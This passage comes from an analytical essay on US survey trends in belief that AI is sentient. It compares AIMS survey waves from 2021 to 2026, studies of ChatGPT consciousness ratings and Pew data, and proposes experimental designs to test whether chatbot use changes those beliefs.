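An experiment could replace most of this guesswork. Researchers would recruit 800 Prolific users and randomly split them into two halves. One half would answer "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether ChatGPT is sentient, and the other half would get the slider. Both groups would then come from the same sample and be asked about the same chatbot on the same date.

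### Five waves of the AIMS survey

Change over time is easier to judge when the same researchers repeat a question and recruit people in the same way. Sentience Institute has put 86 AIMS questions to five separate samples of US adults:

| Wave | Respondents |
| --- | --- |
| November to December 2021 | 1,232 |
| April to June 2023 | 1,169 |
| November to December 2024 | 1,099 |
| November 2025 | 1,151 |
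| November 2026 | 1,344 |

The survey has changed only slightly in five years, although Gault (2026), in *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*, writes that it has not changed. In 2023 the researchers swapped the codes that people typed for "never" and "it has already happened" in two questions about timing. This should not have affected answers to the question about whether sentient AI exists.

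In 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, 18% of respondents said some AI was already sentient. The share was about one in five in 2023 and 17% in both 2024 and 2026. The margin of error for the difference between 2021 and 2026 is about 3 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 2.

Answers to other questions changed more. The share who agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect fell from 75% to 64%, and support for welfare standards to protect them fell from 59% to 51%. According to Gault, the share who expected sentient AI to harm people rose from 69% to more than 82%. A person can change their mind about how to treat sentient AI and what it might do without changing their mind about whether it exists.

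People also rated how far existing AIs have various mental capacities. Sentience Institute reports that attributed emotions and feelings rose between 2021 and 2023 and had returned to their 2021 level by 2026. The rise was small, with Anthis and colleagues reporting an average rating for feelings of 33.7 out of 100 in 2021 and 36.5 in 2023. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, compared 93 results from those two waves and found nine significant changes after correcting for the chance findings that so many comparisons would produce. Mind perception as a whole was one of the nine, but they single out the belief that AI can think analytically, not the belief that it feels.

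A rating scale can pick up a shift that a yes-or-no question misses. If everyone who rated an AI's feelings at 20 moved up to 25, the average would rise, but probably nobody would switch from "no" to "yes".

### From 67% to 57%

The two ChatGPT studies seem to show a faster change. Between mid-2023 and mid-2024, the share of people who thought there was some possibility that ChatGPT was conscious fell by ten percentage points. The margin of error for that difference is about seven points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

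The later study also differed by including the advice task, which Colombatto and colleagues suspected might have affected the ratings. But ratings were slightly higher, not lower, among people who had already done the task.

The task could also have lowered the share through its memory checks, which led the researchers to exclude 82 people, some of whom were probably careless. Someone who clicks at random on a hundred-point scale almost never lands on 1, so they nearly always count as seeing a possibility. If a tenth of the 2023 sample clicked at random, the share among the rest would have been 63%. On that assumption, stricter exclusions in 2024 could account for up to four of the ten points.

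A real fall is plausible too. AIMS respondents attributed more feelings to AI in spring 2023 than in 2021 or 2026. The 67% figure dates from about the same time, when ChatGPT was months old and many people were trying a fluent chatbot for the first time. The novelty may since have worn off. The share of AIMS respondents who said that some AI is sentient fell by about three points between 2023 and 2024, which fits this explanation, but aQdrop that small would not be unusual even if opinion hadn't changed.

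### Why the AIMS line is flat

The share of people who say sentient AI exists barely moved between 2021 and 2026, even though chatbots improved greatly and far more people began to use them. The simplest explanation is that most people formed a view about machines and feelings long before ChatGPT and have kept it. One respondent in 2026 called AI tools "non-living", and someone who thinks that way has no need to change their answer when a new model comes out.

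The share can stay stable even if individuals change their opinions, though, and AIMS can't detect this because it recruits new people for each wave. Interviewing the same people twice would help.

A constant rate of careless answers can explain why the published share is too high, but it can explain why the share is flat only if there are hardly any sincere believers to begin with. Suppose that 10% of respondents in every wave say yes to everything, regardless of the news about AI. Among the others, 9% would have said yes in 2021 and 8% in 2026, so the published figures would be about twice as high as they should be. But if sincere belief had doubled from 9% to 18%, the published share would still have risen from 18% to 26%. Trap questions in every wave would help to show whether sincere believers are that rare.

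Opposite changes could also cancel out. Some people may have come to believe that chatbots have minds after months of conversation with one, while others stopped believing it after seeing a chatbot present a made-up restaurant as real. Jacy Reese Anthis, one of the AIMS researchers, told Gault to expect a growing divide between people who care for AI and people who flatly oppose it.

If people were moving towards both extremes, fewer should be unsure. But 37% were unsure in the 2023 supplement and 38% in late 2024, so there was no sign of a split up to then. The 2025 and 2026 figures would be a better test. So would the spread of the 0 to 100 ratings, which can grow while the average stays the same if some people move up and others move down. Sentience Institute shares its data, so outsiders can check both, and could also compare the same age groups across waves.

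The last possibility is that people no longer think of the same thing when they hear "AI". In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked Americans which technology they first think of when they think of AI. The most common answer was chatbots, at 29%. Another 6% named generative AI or language models, and only 8% named robots or science fiction. Pew had never asked this before, so there is no figure for 2021, but few people would have answered "chatbots" then. Half of US adults had heard a lot about AI by 2026, compared with 26% in 2022.

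A shift from picturing robots to picturing chatbots should have lowered the AIMS share, since people say yes less often about ChatGPT than about AI in general. Suppose that 20% of people who picture a robot say yes, and 10% of those who picture a chatbot. If 80% pictured a robot in 2021 and 30% did in 2026, the overall share would have dropped from 18% to 13% without anybody changing their mind about either. For the 2026 share to be 17%, belief about both robots and chatbots would have to rise by four points.

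These numbers are invented, and the AIMS questionnaire limits the problem by defining "robots/AIs" in every wave. Still, this explanation is the most likely to conceal a real increase in belief, because the direction of the bias is known. Researchers could easily test it by following the question about sentient AI with "Which AI were you thinking of?" and by asking about a few fixed examples each year, such as a chatbot and a humanoid robot.

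### Whether using chatbots makes people believe

In the 2023 ChatGPT study, people who used ChatGPT more attributed more consciousness to it. The 2024 study had a similar result for people who often used companion apps. These correlations don't by themselves show that talking to chatbots persuades people that chatbots are conscious.

The influence could run the other way, because someone who thinks a chatbot understands them has a reason to talk to it more. In the University of Waterloo announcement of the 2023 study, the researchers suggested that believing in AI consciousness could change how people interact with AI and strengthen social bonds with it. Loneliness or enthusiasm for technology could also lead a person both to use chatbots and to think well of them. Part of the link could also come from respondents who habitually pick high answers.

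Prolific users had more experience with AI than the usual AIMS respondents but were less likely to think that sentient AI existed. Within the samples, though, people with more exposure to AI attributed more mind to it. Either comparison alone could therefore mislead someone about the effect of familiarity, since the first suggests that it makes people sceptical and the second suggests the opposite.

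Gault's article opens with the claim that the more people interact with AI, the more they dislike it. Use of AI and negative opinions of it both rose over the same years, but the people whose opinions worsened may not be the ones who use it most.

The share of AIMS respondents who say that sentient AI exists has stayed flat, which puts a rough limit on how much using ChatGPT can affect that belief. According to Pew, the share of adults who use ChatGPT more than doubled between 2023 and 2026 to 44%, a rise of at least 22 points, though Pew changed its wording in between. If using ChatGPT made a person 30 points more likely to say that sentient AI exists, the new users should have raised the AIMS share by about 7 points. The share did not rise by that much, so the effect is probably smaller, unless something else offset it. An effect of 10 points would have raised the share by only about 2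 points, which is too little for the survey to detect.

There is some evidence that exposure has an immediate effect. Colombatto and colleagues cite a finding that people attribute more mental capacities to language models after seeing as few as three of their answers. But the effect could fade within a day, or reverse after hundreds of answers.

To find out whether months of chatbot use change people's beliefs about chatbot consciousness, researchers would have to assign that use at random. They could recruit adults who don't use chatbots, give half of them a free subscription and a reason to use it, and ask everyone about chatbot consciousness before and after three months. With about 680 people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in the share who think chatbots are conscious. If only half of the subscribers used the chatbot, the expected difference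 would shrink to two and a half points, and the study would need almost four times as many participants.
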